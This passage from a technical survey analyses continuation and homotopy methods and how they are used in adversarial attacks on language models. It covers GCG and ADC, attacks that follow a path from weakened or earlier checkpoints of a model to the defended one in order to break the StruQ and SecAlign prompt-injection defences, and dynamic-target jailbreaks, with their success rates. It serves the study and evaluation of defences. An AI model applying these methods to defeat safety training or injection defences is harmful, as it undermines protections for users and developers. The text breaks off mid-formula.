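*Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) notes that a continuation method can start from infinitely many easy problems and turn each into the hard one in infinitely many ways, and that the quality of the result depends critically on the choice. An easy problem that looks like the hard one is not necessarily a good choice. Dunlavy and O'Leary minimised $\sin x + \sin Nx$, a rippled wave, starting either from $-\sin x + \sin Nx$, which has the same ripples, or from a parabola. The parabola did better when there were many ripples. The global minimum of the rippled starting function was far from the target's, with many local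 minima in between.

### How paths break

A path can turn back. In the blend of $f$ with $x^2 + x$, the poorer minimum exists only for $t$ above about 0.426. As we follow it backwards from $t = 1$, it moves from 1.347 to 0.665, where it meets the top of the hill and both disappear. At this turning point, or fold, $H_{xx}$ is zero. A method that can only change $t$ in one direction cannot follow the path past the fold. Keller describes pseudo-arclength continuation, which gets past it by measuring progress along the curve and letting $t$ reverse.

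Paths can also split. If we drop the $+x$ from both functions, leaving $f = x^4 - 4x^2$ and $g = x^2$, the blend has a single minimum at zero until $t = 0.2$. Zero then becomes a maximum, and two new minima branch off at $\pm\sqrt{(5t-1)/(2t)}$, which is called a pitchfork bifurcation. Rounding errors can determine which branch a search follows, whereas the $+x$ term determined it in the original example.

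Each minimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a given local search ends up there. Even on a smooth path, if $t$ changes too much in one step, the old solution may lie in the basin of a different minimum, and the search then switches paths without warning. Classical path-following programs take elaborate measures to avoid this. Dunlavy and O'Leary instead let the search jump to another path where necessary, so they avoid the complicated handling of paths that end, split or turn back.

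### What the theorems guarantee

For a general function, the procedure of Dunlavy and O'Leary is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum of $f$. They cite a stronger result for when $f$ is smooth enough and convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. If $g$ is the parabola $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$, then for almost every $x_0$ a path of finite length leads to the global minimum. But a convex function has no poor local minima, so this guarantee does not cover the problem continuation is meant to solve.

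Their main theorem for harder functions concerns a variant that also tries a random point at each step and keeps the better result. Suppose that from some value $t^*$ onwards the path leading to the global minimum of $f$ is also the lowest at every $t$. Let $V_j$ be the share of the search region that lies in its basin at step $j$. With small enough steps, a search that is not yet on this path finds it with probability

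$$1 - \prod_{j}(1 - V_j),$$

where the product runs over the steps from $t^*$ to 1.

For the blend with $x^2 - x$, $t^*$ is 0.5. In the region from −2 to 2, the right basin takes up 52% at $t = 0.75$ and 53% at $t = 1$, so two random points return the search to the right basin with probability 78%. Two random starting points on $f$ itself succeed with the same probability. Dunlavy and O'Leary observe that following the path helps only if the right basin is larger along the way than at the end.

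### Smoothing

Blurring $f$ avoids the need to pick an easy problem by hand. Gaussian smoothing replaces the value at each point by an average over random points around it,

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x + \sigma z)\right],$$

where $z$ follows a standard normal distribution. The search starts with a large $\sigma$ and reduces it to zero. For the example function,

$$F_\sigma(x) = x^4 + (6\sigma^2 - 4)\,x^2 + x + \text{constant},$$

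which is convex once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.82. Its minimum moves from −0.237 at $\sigma = 1$ through −1.207 at $\sigma = 0.5$ to the global minimum at −1.473.

Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, bound the value that such a search reaches. If $\hat{x}$ is its end point and $f^\dagger$ is the minimum of the smoothed function at the start, then

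$$f(\hat{x}) \le w_1 f^\dagger + w_2\sqrt{\alpha}.$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ do not depend on $f$. Mobahi and Fisher call $\alpha$ the optimization complexity. It grows with the amount of rapid variation in $f$, so the guarantee is better for smoother functions. For functions built from Gaussian bumps, one can compute the bound without running the search. The theorem assumes that a continuous path exists, which Mobahi and Fisher note is ensured if the second derivative is nonsingular all along the path. The bound limits how bad the end point can be but does not guarantee that it is the global minimum.

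Smoothing fails on some easily constructed functions. Let $f$ be flat apart from two Gaussian-shaped wells, one at $x = 0$ with depth 1 and width 1, the other at $x = 4$ with depth 2 and width 0.1. Smoothing multiplies the depth of a well of width $\delta$ by $\delta/\sqrt{\delta^2 + \sigma^2}$. At $\sigma = 1$ the wide well is still 0.71 deep, but the narrow one is only 0.20 deep. The search settles in the wide well and stays there, although the narrow one is twice as deep in the original function. In $d$ dimensions the factor is raised to the power $d$, so narrow wells fade much faster.

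Gal, Wu Fung and Haber (2026), in *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy*, attribute a weakness of this kind to plain averaging, which weights good and bad regions equally. They instead average $\exp(-f/\lambda)$, which gives exponentially more weight to low values of $f$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the narrow well in the example remains the deeper of the two.

Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, do prove convergence to a global minimum, for a restricted class of functions. They average over a ball of radius $\delta$ and halve the radius at each stage. A function in their class, which they call $\sigma$-nice (here $\sigma$ measures curvature, not the width of the blur), meets two conditions at every $\delta$:

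- The minimum moves by at most $\delta/2$ when the radius falls from $\delta$ to $\delta/2$.
- Within a distance of $3\delta$ from its minimum, the smoothed function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a fixed parabola.

The proof shows that each stage starts close enough to its minimum for descent to work. If $r$ is the next radius, half the current one, each stage ends within $r/2$ of its minimum, and the next minimum is at most $r$ from the current one. The next stage therefore starts within $1.5r$ of its minimum, well inside the region of radius $3r$ where descent works. With high probability, the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the global minimum in about $1/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ gradient steps. If it can observe only the function's values, it needs about $d^2/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^4)$ steps in $d$ dimensions.

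The two-well function violates the first condition because its minimum jumps from one well to the other as the radius shrinks. The function $x^4 - 4x^2 + x$ violates the second because, at $\delta = 1$, its smoothed version still has a hill within 3 of the minimum. Smoothing still finds the function's global minimum, so the conditions are sufficient for success but not always necessary. Hazan and colleagues leave open whether a weaker property would suffice.

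### Paths and restarts

Solving a series of problems takes more computation than solving one, and an ordinary search could use that extra computation to try new starting points. Dunlavy and O'Leary ran 100 trials of several methods on a test function with 100 variables. Its global minimum has a fairly wide basin, but narrow local minima surround it. The first three columns below come from their results, with computation rescaled so that one ordinary descent equals 1. The last column gives the calculated chance that at least one of several independent descents succeeds, if each has a 20% chance and together they use the same total computation.

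| Method | Success rate | Cost | Random restarts at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary descent | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Path, 4 steps | 43% | 3.4 | 53% |
| Path, 8 steps | 36% | 6.5 | 76% |
| Path with random perturbations, 1 step | 44% | 2.0 | 36% |
| Path with random perturbations, 2 steps | 70% | 5.6 | 71% |
| Path with random perturbations, 4 steps | 94% | 19.9 | 99% |

Following a path clearly outperforms restarts with the same number of starting points, but mostly not with the same amount of computation. The one path method that beats restarts at equal computation takes a single step, so it barely follows a path. On smaller versions of the problem, with up to ten variables and an equal limit on function evaluations, restarts failed in 4 of 200 runs, while the perturbed path failed in 1 run with one step and in 16 with eight.

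These results cover one family of test functions, and a well-matched easy problem could change them. They do show that a fair test of a path-following attack needs a fixed-target baseline with multiple starts and the same computing budget. Otherwise, any gain may come from the extra computation.

### When the variable is a string of tokens

The theorems above assume that $x$ can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but the smallest possible change to a prompt swaps one token for another. With a suffix of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 such swaps, of which GCG tries 512 per step.

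GCG computes a gradient by treating tokens as points in a continuous space. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Functional Homotopy* that its top-ranked swap is the best one for a linear approximation of the loss, which is accurate for tiny changes, but two tokens can be far apart. In their tests, gradients were only marginally better than random choice for picking tokens. This fits Geisler and colleagues' finding that random proposals work well when a good objective selects among them. Wang and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard without assumptions about the model, so no efficient method is likely to work for every possible model, though real models may be easier.

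Without a derivative in $x$, the implicit function theorem does not apply and no continuous path of prompts exists. The best prompt stays the same while $t$ changes and then jumps. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, each either A or B, with these losses:

| Prompt | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AB | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BA | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BB | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The losses change smoothly with $t$. At $t = 0.5$ the best prompt switches from AA to BB, but a search that swaps one token at a time has to pass through AB or BA, which are both worse. The search therefore stays at AA and finishes with a loss of 1, however small the steps in $t$.

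A weaker guarantee does carry over. If a step in $t$ changes no prompt's loss by more than $\varepsilon$, then after the step the old best prompt's loss is within $2\varepsilon$ of the new minimum. But the guarantee loosens with every step unless the search keeps finding better prompts, and the new best prompt may be many token swaps away from the old one. Wang and colleagues accordingly say only that neighbouring problems are likely to have similar solutions. For attacks on language models, continuation is therefore a heuristic that experiments have to justify.

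### What an attack can vary

In an attack, $t$ can control any part of the problem that the attacker is able to make easier:

- The model's parameters. The attack starts on a weakened version of the model and works back to the original.
- The target. The attack first aims at text that the model is already fairly likely to produce, then changes the target as the model's answers change.
- The constraint on the input. The attack first allows inputs that are not real text, then tightens the rules until only real tokens remain.
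- The request. The attack starts with a request that the model almost answers and reuses the resulting suffix on harder ones. Zou and colleagues did something related when they optimised one suffix for many requests, adding a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

Whichever of these the attack varies, it has to finish on the real problem. A success against a weakened model, or with an input no user could type, is only an intermediate step.

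*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) varies the constraint. Its attack, ADC, works on mixtures of tokens, as PGD does. It represents each suffix token as a list of weights, one per vocabulary token, that add up to 1. A real token has a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Simply replacing each mixture with its largest component at the end of the attack raises the loss sharply, because the best mixtures usually spread their weight over many tokens.

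ADC therefore limits how many weights may differ from zero, and tightens the limit as the search improves. The limit is $S = e^{w}$, where $w$ is the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly. With ten wrong predictions, $S$ is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. With three, $S$ is about 20, and with none, $S$ is 1, so only real tokens remain. When $S$ is fractional, the attack mixes two limits. At $S = 1.2$, for example, four of the twenty positions may use two tokens each and the other sixteen only one.

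This schedule is looser than the classical one because it responds to the search instead of following a fixed timetable. It also cannot avoid a final jump, because the search can move continuously between any two tokens while mixtures are allowed, but the permitted points are isolated once only pure tokens remain. *Homotopy Methods for Convex Optimization* (2024) gives a similar warning about badly behaved paths in continuous problems, using the example of a region that switches between two separate balls. ADC makes the final jump short by keeping the mixtures nearly pure beforehand.

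Hu and colleagues kept the affirmative target throughout, so their results help explain why earlier searches failed. On Zephyr R2D2, a model trained against GCG-style attacks, earlier token-level attacks succeeded on almost no requests. ADC succeeded on 26.5%, with a maximum compute 7% below GCG's. The affirmative target was evidently good enough for those requests, and the earlier searches had failed to find a prompt that worked. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the gradual constraint, because ADC also runs sixteen random starts in parallel, uses a different optimiser, and stops as soon as any candidate produces a jailbreak.

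### Deceptive objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, make a separate argument against fixed objectives in evolutionary search, where a program repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps the best. They call an objective deceptive if improving the score leads the search away from the solution. In their main example, rewarding a simulated robot for ending up close to a maze's exit drives it into dead ends that are near the exit in a straight line, while the real route first leads away.

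They replaced this reward with novelty search, which ignores the exit and favours robots that end up somewhere earlier robots had not. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the distance reward.

A deceptive objective has its optimum in the right place but can lead a local search away from it. The distance to the exit is zero only at the exit, so a perfect optimiser would solve the maze. The function $x^4 - 4x^2 + x$ is also deceptive for a local search that starts at $x = 1$, because the downhill direction points away from the global minimum. With an inconsistent objective, such as the affirmative target, even a perfect optimiser can reach the wrong answer.

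An affirmative target could have both faults. In the run that Geisler and colleagues traced, the affirmative text became less likely once the greedy answer was harmful, so an attack that rewarded only that text would have worked against this part of the route. Deception also makes a failed search harder to interpret. A deceived search can improve steadily and then stall, so its record looks much like that of a search against a model with nothing left to find.

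Continuation deals with deception by keeping the final objective and changing the problems that lead up to it, so it needs a good easy problem to start from. Novelty search can handle deception without one, but it depends on a limited range of behaviours to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search lost most of its advantage. The space of possible prompts is closer to the open maze, which is a reason to expect that an attack rewarding only unfamiliar answers would also need some measure of harm to guide it.

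## Attacks that start from weaker versions of the model

A model's parameters, unlike prompts, can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and training moves them in small steps. Functional homotopy, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, uses weakened versions of the attacked model as the easy problems that a continuation method needs.

### Weakening the model and working back

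The loss in an attack depends on both the prompt $x$ and the parameters $\theta$, so we can write it as $L(x, \theta)$. Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts $\theta$, while an attack holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$. Wang and colleagues call this relationship functional duality, and their method uses both sides of it:

1. Starting from the original parameters $\theta_0$, fine-tune the model so that the loss falls and the target text becomes more likely. Save the versions $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ that arise along the way, of which the last is the weakest.
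2. Search for a prompt that works on $\theta_K$.
3. Use that prompt as the starting point for a search against $\theta_{K-1}$, and continue in the same way back to $\theta_0$.

Fine-tuning is the easy part, because gradient descent works well on continuous parameters. The search over prompts is still discrete, but it can always start close to a prompt that worked on a nearly identical model.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit with sublevel sets. Suppose an attack succeeds once the loss is at or below some threshold $\tau$. The prompts that work on version $k$ then form the set

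$$S_k = \{x : L(x, \theta_k) \le \tau\}.$$

This set is large and easy to hit for the weakest version, but it may be tiny for the original model. Going back through the saved versions shrinks the set gradually, so after each small change the search needs to move only a short way to get back inside it.

Suppose that one in a million of the prompts that work on the weakest version of the model also work on the original, and that the set of working prompts shrinks tenfold at each of six steps between them. Drawing at random from the largest set would take about a million tries on average to find a prompt that works on the original. A search that could draw at random from each set it reached would need about ten tries per step, or sixty in all. Real searches need more tries because they change one token at a time and cannot move freely within a set.

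The sublevel sets of consecutive versions also need to overlap. If going from one version to the next changes no prompt's loss by more than $\varepsilon$, then a prompt with a loss of at most $\tau - \varepsilon$ on the weaker version still works on the stronger one. When the versions are closely spaced, $\varepsilon$ is small, so a prompt needs only a small margin to keep working. But a set can break into separate pieces as it shrinks, and the search may be in a piece that later disappears, so overlap doesn't guarantee that the method will work.

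### The same search with and without the path

Wang and colleagues tested 200 requests on four open models. Their search proposes random token swaps and keeps the best, without using gradients. They ran it both directly on the original model and along the path of weakened versions. The table gives the success rates after 1,000 iterations.

| Attacked model | Random search, direct | Random search, along the path |
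|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 76.5% |

On the other two models, Mistral and Vicuna, every method already had a success rate close to 100%, so no gap could appear. An evaluator who had tested only those two would have concluded that the path makes no difference.

With 200 requests, sampling error cannot explain the gaps on the Llama models. A difference in computation might explain part of them, because the count of 1,000 iterations excludes iterations spent on intermediate versions of the model where the attack failed, and fine-tuning the model also takes computation.

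The target text was the same in both columns. It was good enough for 199 of the 200 requests on Llama 2, so the direct search's failures there had little to do with the choice of target. Geisler and colleagues kept the direct search but improved the goal, and reached 56% on the same model. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference suggests the lack of a path was the greater obstacle on Llama 2. On Llama 3 the two approaches did about equally well, at 76.5% and 73%.

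### How much token gradients help

The random search was a deliberate choice, given Wang and colleagues' finding that gradients pick tokens barely better than chance.

Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding. If the suffix has embedding $e$ at some position, GCG's linear approximation estimates the effect of a replacement token with embedding $e_v$ as

$$L(e_v) - L(e) \approx \nabla L(e) \cdot (e_v - e).$$

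A one-dimensional example shows how this fails for distant tokens. If the loss is $L(e) = (e-1)^2$ and the current token is at $e = 0$, the slope is −2. For a token at 0.8, the formula predicts a fall of 1.6, and the loss falls by 0.96. For a token at 3, the formula predicts a fall of 6, but the loss rises by 3. Ranking by the gradient puts the token at 3 first because it is farther away, even though it raises the loss. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes this bias in GCG, where a distant token can outrank one that lies closer to the direction of steepest descent.

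GCG works despite the gradient's inaccuracy because it checks the true loss of its candidates before choosing one. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) gives that inaccuracy as the reason the check is necessary. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute. The prediction does not have to be exact, since the attack still uses the true loss to choose each swap.

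Gradients still have some use, however. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) followed GCG for 1,000 iterations and found that the best swaps usually replaced tokens whose own gradient value was positive. The gradient may therefore help identify which position to change even when it is a poor guide to the new token. Wang and colleagues' own results also show some benefit, since both of their figures for GCG on Llama 2, 63.5% and 69.5%, are well above the random search's 37.5%. A slight advantage in each proposal could add up over hundreds of steps. But the path raised the success rate by 62 points, about twice as much as the gradients did.

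### An audit using a defence's own checkpoints

*Alignment Under Pressure* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to prompt injection, but without deliberately weakening the model. Fine-tuning an undefended model to resist injections already produces a series of intermediate versions, called checkpoints, which form a path from the easy problem of attacking the undefended model to the hard problem of attacking the final one.

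Yang and colleagues audited two defences. StruQ marks which part of the input is the user's instructions and which is only data, and trains the model to follow instructions only in the first part. SecAlign adds training on pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the one that responds to the user over the one that obeys the injected instruction. Yang and colleagues retrained both defences on three models with the published code and kept the checkpoints.

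Checkpoint-GCG runs ordinary GCG on the undefended model, then on each selected checkpoint in turn, starting from the suffix found in the previous run. It spends up to 1,000 steps on each checkpoint but moves on early if the best loss has not improved for 250 steps. The main tests used about 100 checkpoints per defended model, chosen from points in training where the gradient was large. In plain gradient descent, larger gradients move the parameters farther, so this rule places more checkpoints where the model is changing quickly.

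In each of the 50 test tasks, the data contained an injected instruction to print one fixed word, followed by a 20-token suffix. The attack succeeded if the model's answer began with that word. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 98% to 100% of the tasks against the undefended models. The next table gives the results with the defences in place. The third column shows the GCG results originally published for the two defences, and the fifth shows the results when GCG ran for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used on the same task.

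| Defence | Model | GCG, originally published | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama 3 8B | 4% | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral 7B | 15% | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2 1.5B | – | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral 7B | 1% | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2 1.5B | – | 32% | 32% | 84% |

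(For the 500-step run against StruQ on Llama 3, Yang and colleagues elsewhere give 42% instead of 26%.)

The rise from near zero to 100% on StruQ and 96% on SecAlign has more than one cause. Against StruQ on Mistral, the success rate of ordinary GCG rose from 15% to 88% without using any checkpoints. Yang and colleagues found that the original evaluation code optimised the suffix for one prompt template but tested it with another. This probably explains much of the difference from the published results, although the retraining also did not exactly replicate the original.

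Extra steps added little, except against StruQ on Llama 3. The remaining difference, between the last two columns, averages 50 percentage points. The difference is only 10 points for StruQ on Mistral, where the direct attack had little room to improve, but 76 points for SecAlign on Llama 3.

### Fewer checkpoints, fewer successes

If the path causes the gain, removing parts of it should weaken the attack. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with SecAlign, using 20 tasks, by raising the gradient threshold for selecting checkpoints so that fewer qualified.

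| Checkpoints used | Success rate | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 100% | 3,077 |
| 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| 41 | 90% | 1,764 |
| 29 | 90% | 1,475 |
| 19 | 50% | 1,721 |
| 12 | 45% | 1,213 |
| 5 | 20% | 798 |

With 19 checkpoints, the attack took more steps than with 29 and succeeded on far fewer tasks, so the number of steps cannot explain the drop. Using all 898 checkpoints worked no better than using 64 and took twice as many steps. These figures come from only 20 tasks, and the 100% in the first row corresponds to 88% in the larger test, but the trend is clear.

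Yang and colleagues also followed one task in detail. The suffix that broke the undefended model worked almost as well on the next checkpoint. At later checkpoints, the probability of success often dropped from one to the next, and a few GCG steps restored it. When GCG instead restarted at each checkpoint from its usual row of exclamation marks, it made progress on the early checkpoints, but a few checkpoints later its chance of success stayed near zero.

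The intermediate suffixes also made progress against the final model before they broke it. Yang and colleagues gave the fully defended model the suffix from each checkpoint and measured its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. Suffixes from the first few checkpoints hardly changed these weights. Those from roughly the 10th to the 50th training step quickly shifted attention from the user's request to the injected text, and the attack spent most of its steps on those checkpoints.

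Following the checkpoints also helps with BEAST, a search that, unlike GCG, uses no gradients. The direct BEAST attack on SecAlign failed on all 20 tasks, while the version that followed the checkpoints succeeded on 80%.

### Other starting points

A path supplies a good starting point, so it is fair to ask whether a cheaper one would have done as well. Against SecAlign on Llama 3, where Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 88% of the tasks, Yang and colleagues tried several:

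- GCG's usual exclamation marks gave 6%.
- The target word, repeated to fill the suffix, also gave 6%.
- Random strings, with a restart whenever progress stopped, gave 6% as well.
- A suffix that had already worked on another task gave 16%.

They also tried three published improvements to GCG itself, with as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used. The best, which swaps several tokens at once, reached 16%.

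The test with random restarts is weaker than it looks. It had only 500 steps in total, and a restart came only after 250 steps without progress, so it covered at most two starting points per task. A fairer test would spend the path's whole budget on restarts. We can estimate an upper limit for it. Checkpoint-GCG averaged about 3,000 steps per task in the 20-task test, enough for six runs of 500 steps. If every run had an independent 6% chance of success on every task, six runs would succeed on

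$$1 - 0.94^6 \approx 31\%$$

of the tasks, far short of 88%. In reality a task that resists one start is likely to resist the next, so the true figure would be lower.

The evidence that restarts could not have replaced the path is weaker for the other models than for SecAlign on Llama 3. With SecAlign on Mistral, a single run succeeds on 18% of tasks. The same calculation gives 70% for restarts, while the path succeeds on 96%. On Qwen2, the calculation gives 90% for restarts, which is more than the path's 84%.

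A harder version of the task gives evidence on all three models that starting from weaker versions helps. Yang and colleagues looked for one universal suffix, optimising it on ten tasks and testing it on 198 others. Against SecAlign, the suffixes from Checkpoint-GCG worked on 75% to 90% of the new tasks, depending on the model. Ordinary GCG with the same budget broke none of the ten training tasks, and its suffixes worked on at most 3.5% of the new ones.

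### The theoretical argument

Yang and colleagues offer a short argument for why following the checkpoints should help. Let $f(s;\theta)$ be the log-probability of the target text with suffix $s$. The developer's training reduces a loss $\ell(\theta)$ that penalises obeying injections, so one update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla \ell$. To a first approximation, the suffix's score becomes

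$$f(s;\theta_{c+1}) \approx f(s;\theta_c) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta f(s;\theta_c) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_c).$$

An effective defence makes the model less likely to obey, so the two gradients should point in roughly the same direction. Their inner product is then positive, and each update lowers the score of a suffix that used to work. After many updates little of the score may remain, which is why a direct attack on the final model is hard. But each update lowers the score only slightly, so an attack that repairs the suffix after every update has only a small loss to recover each time.

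The second half of the argument assumes that the best suffix varies continuously with $\theta$, so that the previous solution stays in the right basin of attraction. Token strings are discrete, so this cannot be literally true, but the attack only requires that some working suffix lie within a few swaps of the old one. The traced run and the failures with widely spaced checkpoints are both consistent with this. Yang and colleagues call the argument a heuristic.

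### A better path to the same goal

Both studies keep the target fixed during the search. Wang and colleagues use one text for each request, and Yang and colleagues use one word throughout. Since the direct and path-following searches use the same target text, a better target cannot explain the difference between them.

The injection test shows this especially clearly because printing the word is itself the failure, as it was when Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ. Checking an answer's first word also leaves almost no room for judging errors. Running GCG for an equal number of steps rules out the simplest kind of insufficient search, where a single run needed more steps. For SecAlign on Llama 3, the estimate for restarts makes too few restarts an unlikely explanation too. The remaining explanation is that a working suffix existed but the search had no path to it.

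In the injection test, the direct attack missed most of the vulnerability even though its target was right. These results therefore cannot support the claim that fixed targets are bad targets. They also mean that changing the target is not the only remedy for a failed fixed-target test, and sometimes not the relevant one.

For jailbreaks, where the target text is only a stand-in for harm, Yang and colleagues report a smaller gain. They applied Checkpoint-GCG with a five-token suffix to a version of Llama 3 8B that had additional safety training. The success rate rose from 56% with ordinary GCG to 68%, where any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The average score on StrongREJECT, which rates how fully an answer satisfies the harmful request from 0 to 1, rose from 0.34 to 0.50. Ordinary GCG ran for only 500 steps, so some of the gain may come from Checkpoint-GCG's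 extra search steps.

An attack can also succeed without going through weaker versions of the model. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) attacked SecAlign by guiding the search with a loss based on the model's attention heads, the components that compute its attention weights. It succeeded on 57.5% of 40 examples against the defended Llama 3, with a suffix five tokens longer than in its main test. The goal was still to make the model print the fixed word, but the search used the attention-based loss instead of the word's probability. That probability thus seems to be a sound measure of success but a poor guide for a direct search, like the distance to the exit in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

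### Whether real attackers could do this

Outsiders rarely have the checkpoints from a developer's training run, and many attackers do not even have the final parameters. Later work on defences takes this limit into account. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a newer defence against prompt injection, excludes white-box attacks from its threat model (the attackers a defence is meant to withstand), but still reports a 5.8% success rate for a direct GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B. *LocalAlign* (2026) also uses GCG as the optimisation-based attack in its main evaluation, and puts an adaptive black-box attack in an appendix.

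The objection matters for the best-attacker rate $B(c)$, which depends on access, but not for the worst-case rate $W$, which depends only on which inputs exist. Checkpoint-GCG found 20-token suffixes that break the finished, defended model, so $W$ is at least 88% for SecAlign on Llama 3 on those tasks. The same result gives a lower bound on $B(c)$ for someone who has the checkpoints, such as the developer, but not for an outsider. Direct GCG's 5.8% success rate has the opposite limitation, since it is weak evidence about $W$.

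Yang and colleagues also tried to relax the access requirement. One way is to make substitutes for the checkpoints by blending the parameters of the undefended model, $\theta_0$, with those of the defended one, $\theta_C$:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_C.$$

This is the simplest homotopy again, applied to the parameters. It needs only the two end points, which an outsider has if the developer has released both models. Functional homotopy needs only the attacked model, which it fine-tunes to create weaker versions. Withholding the original checkpoints therefore does little to protect a model whose parameters are public. The attacker still needs white-box access, which is why *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, classes functional homotopy as a white-box attack.

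If a model's parameters are secret, an attacker would have to build a surrogate by applying a published defence to a similar open model and keeping the checkpoints, then find a suffix and try it on the real system. Yang and colleagues tested such transfer with Meta-SecAlign, a later form of SecAlign. When the surrogate came from a different model family, none of the attacks transferred. The attacker therefore needs at least a surrogate from the right family, which they may not be able to identify or obtain. The defence also looks strong against ready-made attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that the defence cut the success rate of one set of injections on Qwen3-4B from 100% to 1%.

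A leaked suffix would remove much of the difficulty, because using it requires no access to the model. The universal suffix for SecAlign on Llama 3 worked on 75% of new tasks from the same dataset and on 40% of 500 tasks from a second dataset. On Mistral, the success rate on the second dataset was 89%.

The practical danger also differs between jailbreaks and injections. Someone who can fine-tune an open model until it answers harmful requests has little reason to search for a suffix that makes the original answer them too, because they can use the fine-tuned copy. An outsider planting an injection has to attack the unmodified model that the victim chose to run, so weakening a private copy helps only if the resulting attack also works on the original.

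## Targets drawn from the model's own answers

Functional homotopy and Checkpoint-GCG change the model during the search but keep the target text. The Dynamic Target Attack, which Xiu and colleagues published in October 2025, uses the original model throughout and replaces the target every round with one of the model's own answers. They revised it in 2026 as the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack.

### One round of the attack

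The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Low temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, while high ones give unlikely tokens a better chance. A safety-trained model usually refuses harmful requests at the low temperatures common in normal use, but Xiu and colleagues expect a more random sample of its answers to include some harmful ones. In the original version, each round has four steps:

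1. Sample 30 answers to the request with the current suffix, at a temperature of 2.
2. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 1, and make the most harmful one the new target.
3. Cut the target to its first 20 tokens, and adjust the suffix in ten gradient steps so that these tokens become more probable at a temperature of 0.7.
4. Begin the next round with the adjusted suffix.

After every gradient step, the attack also generates an ordinary answer at a temperature of 0.7, and it stops early if the judge scores that answer above 0.9. Otherwise it stops after 20 rounds, or 200 gradient steps. The gradient steps work on near-pure mixtures of tokens, much as PGD and ADC do. Additional loss terms keep the suffix fluent and steer it away from words typical of refusals.

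The 2026 version chooses its targets by a broader score. Besides harmfulness, the score covers an answer's relevance and usefulness, how far it avoids refusing, and how feasible it is with the current suffix.

The first target is often still harmless. If all the sampled answers are refusals, the attack targets the least guarded one. A few steps towards that answer can make flat refusals less likely, so the next sample may include something closer to compliance. In one run that Xiu and colleagues traced, the selected targets began as refusals and moved towards compliance, though they moved back towards refusal at one point. This can happen because each target comes only from the latest sample. The REINFORCE attack of Geisler and colleagues guards against this by keeping the most likely harmful answer among its samples once the model has given one.

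Xiu and colleagues also optimised a suffix for the sampled text in the earlier example. The second and third columns give the log-probabilities of the fixed and sampled texts.

| Target text | Before optimisation | After optimisation | Growth in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −52.63 | −39.07 | about 770,000 times |
| Sampled | −36.68 | −28.03 | about 5,700 times |

The fixed text's probability grew far more but still ended below the sampled text's starting probability. In this example, the sampled text did better because it started out more probable. It also needed only a few gradient steps, after which the attack could replace it with a better text.

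### A lower bound for each target

Xiu and colleagues attribute the benefit to density, since their targets lie in regions of the output distribution where the model already puts more probability. We offer a more exact reason, which is our own argument.

The quantity that matters is the total probability of all harmful answers. Zhu and colleagues call the objective based on its logarithm the oracle objective. Every term in the total is positive or zero, so for any single harmful answer $r$,

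$$\log P(\text{harmful} \mid x) \ge \log P(r \mid x).$$

The probability of any one harmful answer is a lower bound on the total probability of harmful answers. An attack with a fixed target raises the probability of one harmful answer, which the attacker chose before seeing how the model responds. Resampling lets the attack switch to another harmful answer, which gives a tighter bound if it is more probable.

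Suppose the fixed text is a complete harmful answer with a probability of one in a billion, and the model has another harmful answer with a probability of 1%. The fixed text's log-probability is −20.7 and the other's is −4.6. A fixed-target attack has to make its text ten million times as probable before its bound is as good as the one the second answer gives without any optimisation. The attacker doesn't know about the second answer, but sampling may reveal it. The chance that it appears at least once among $N$ independent samples is

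$$1 - 0.99^N,$$

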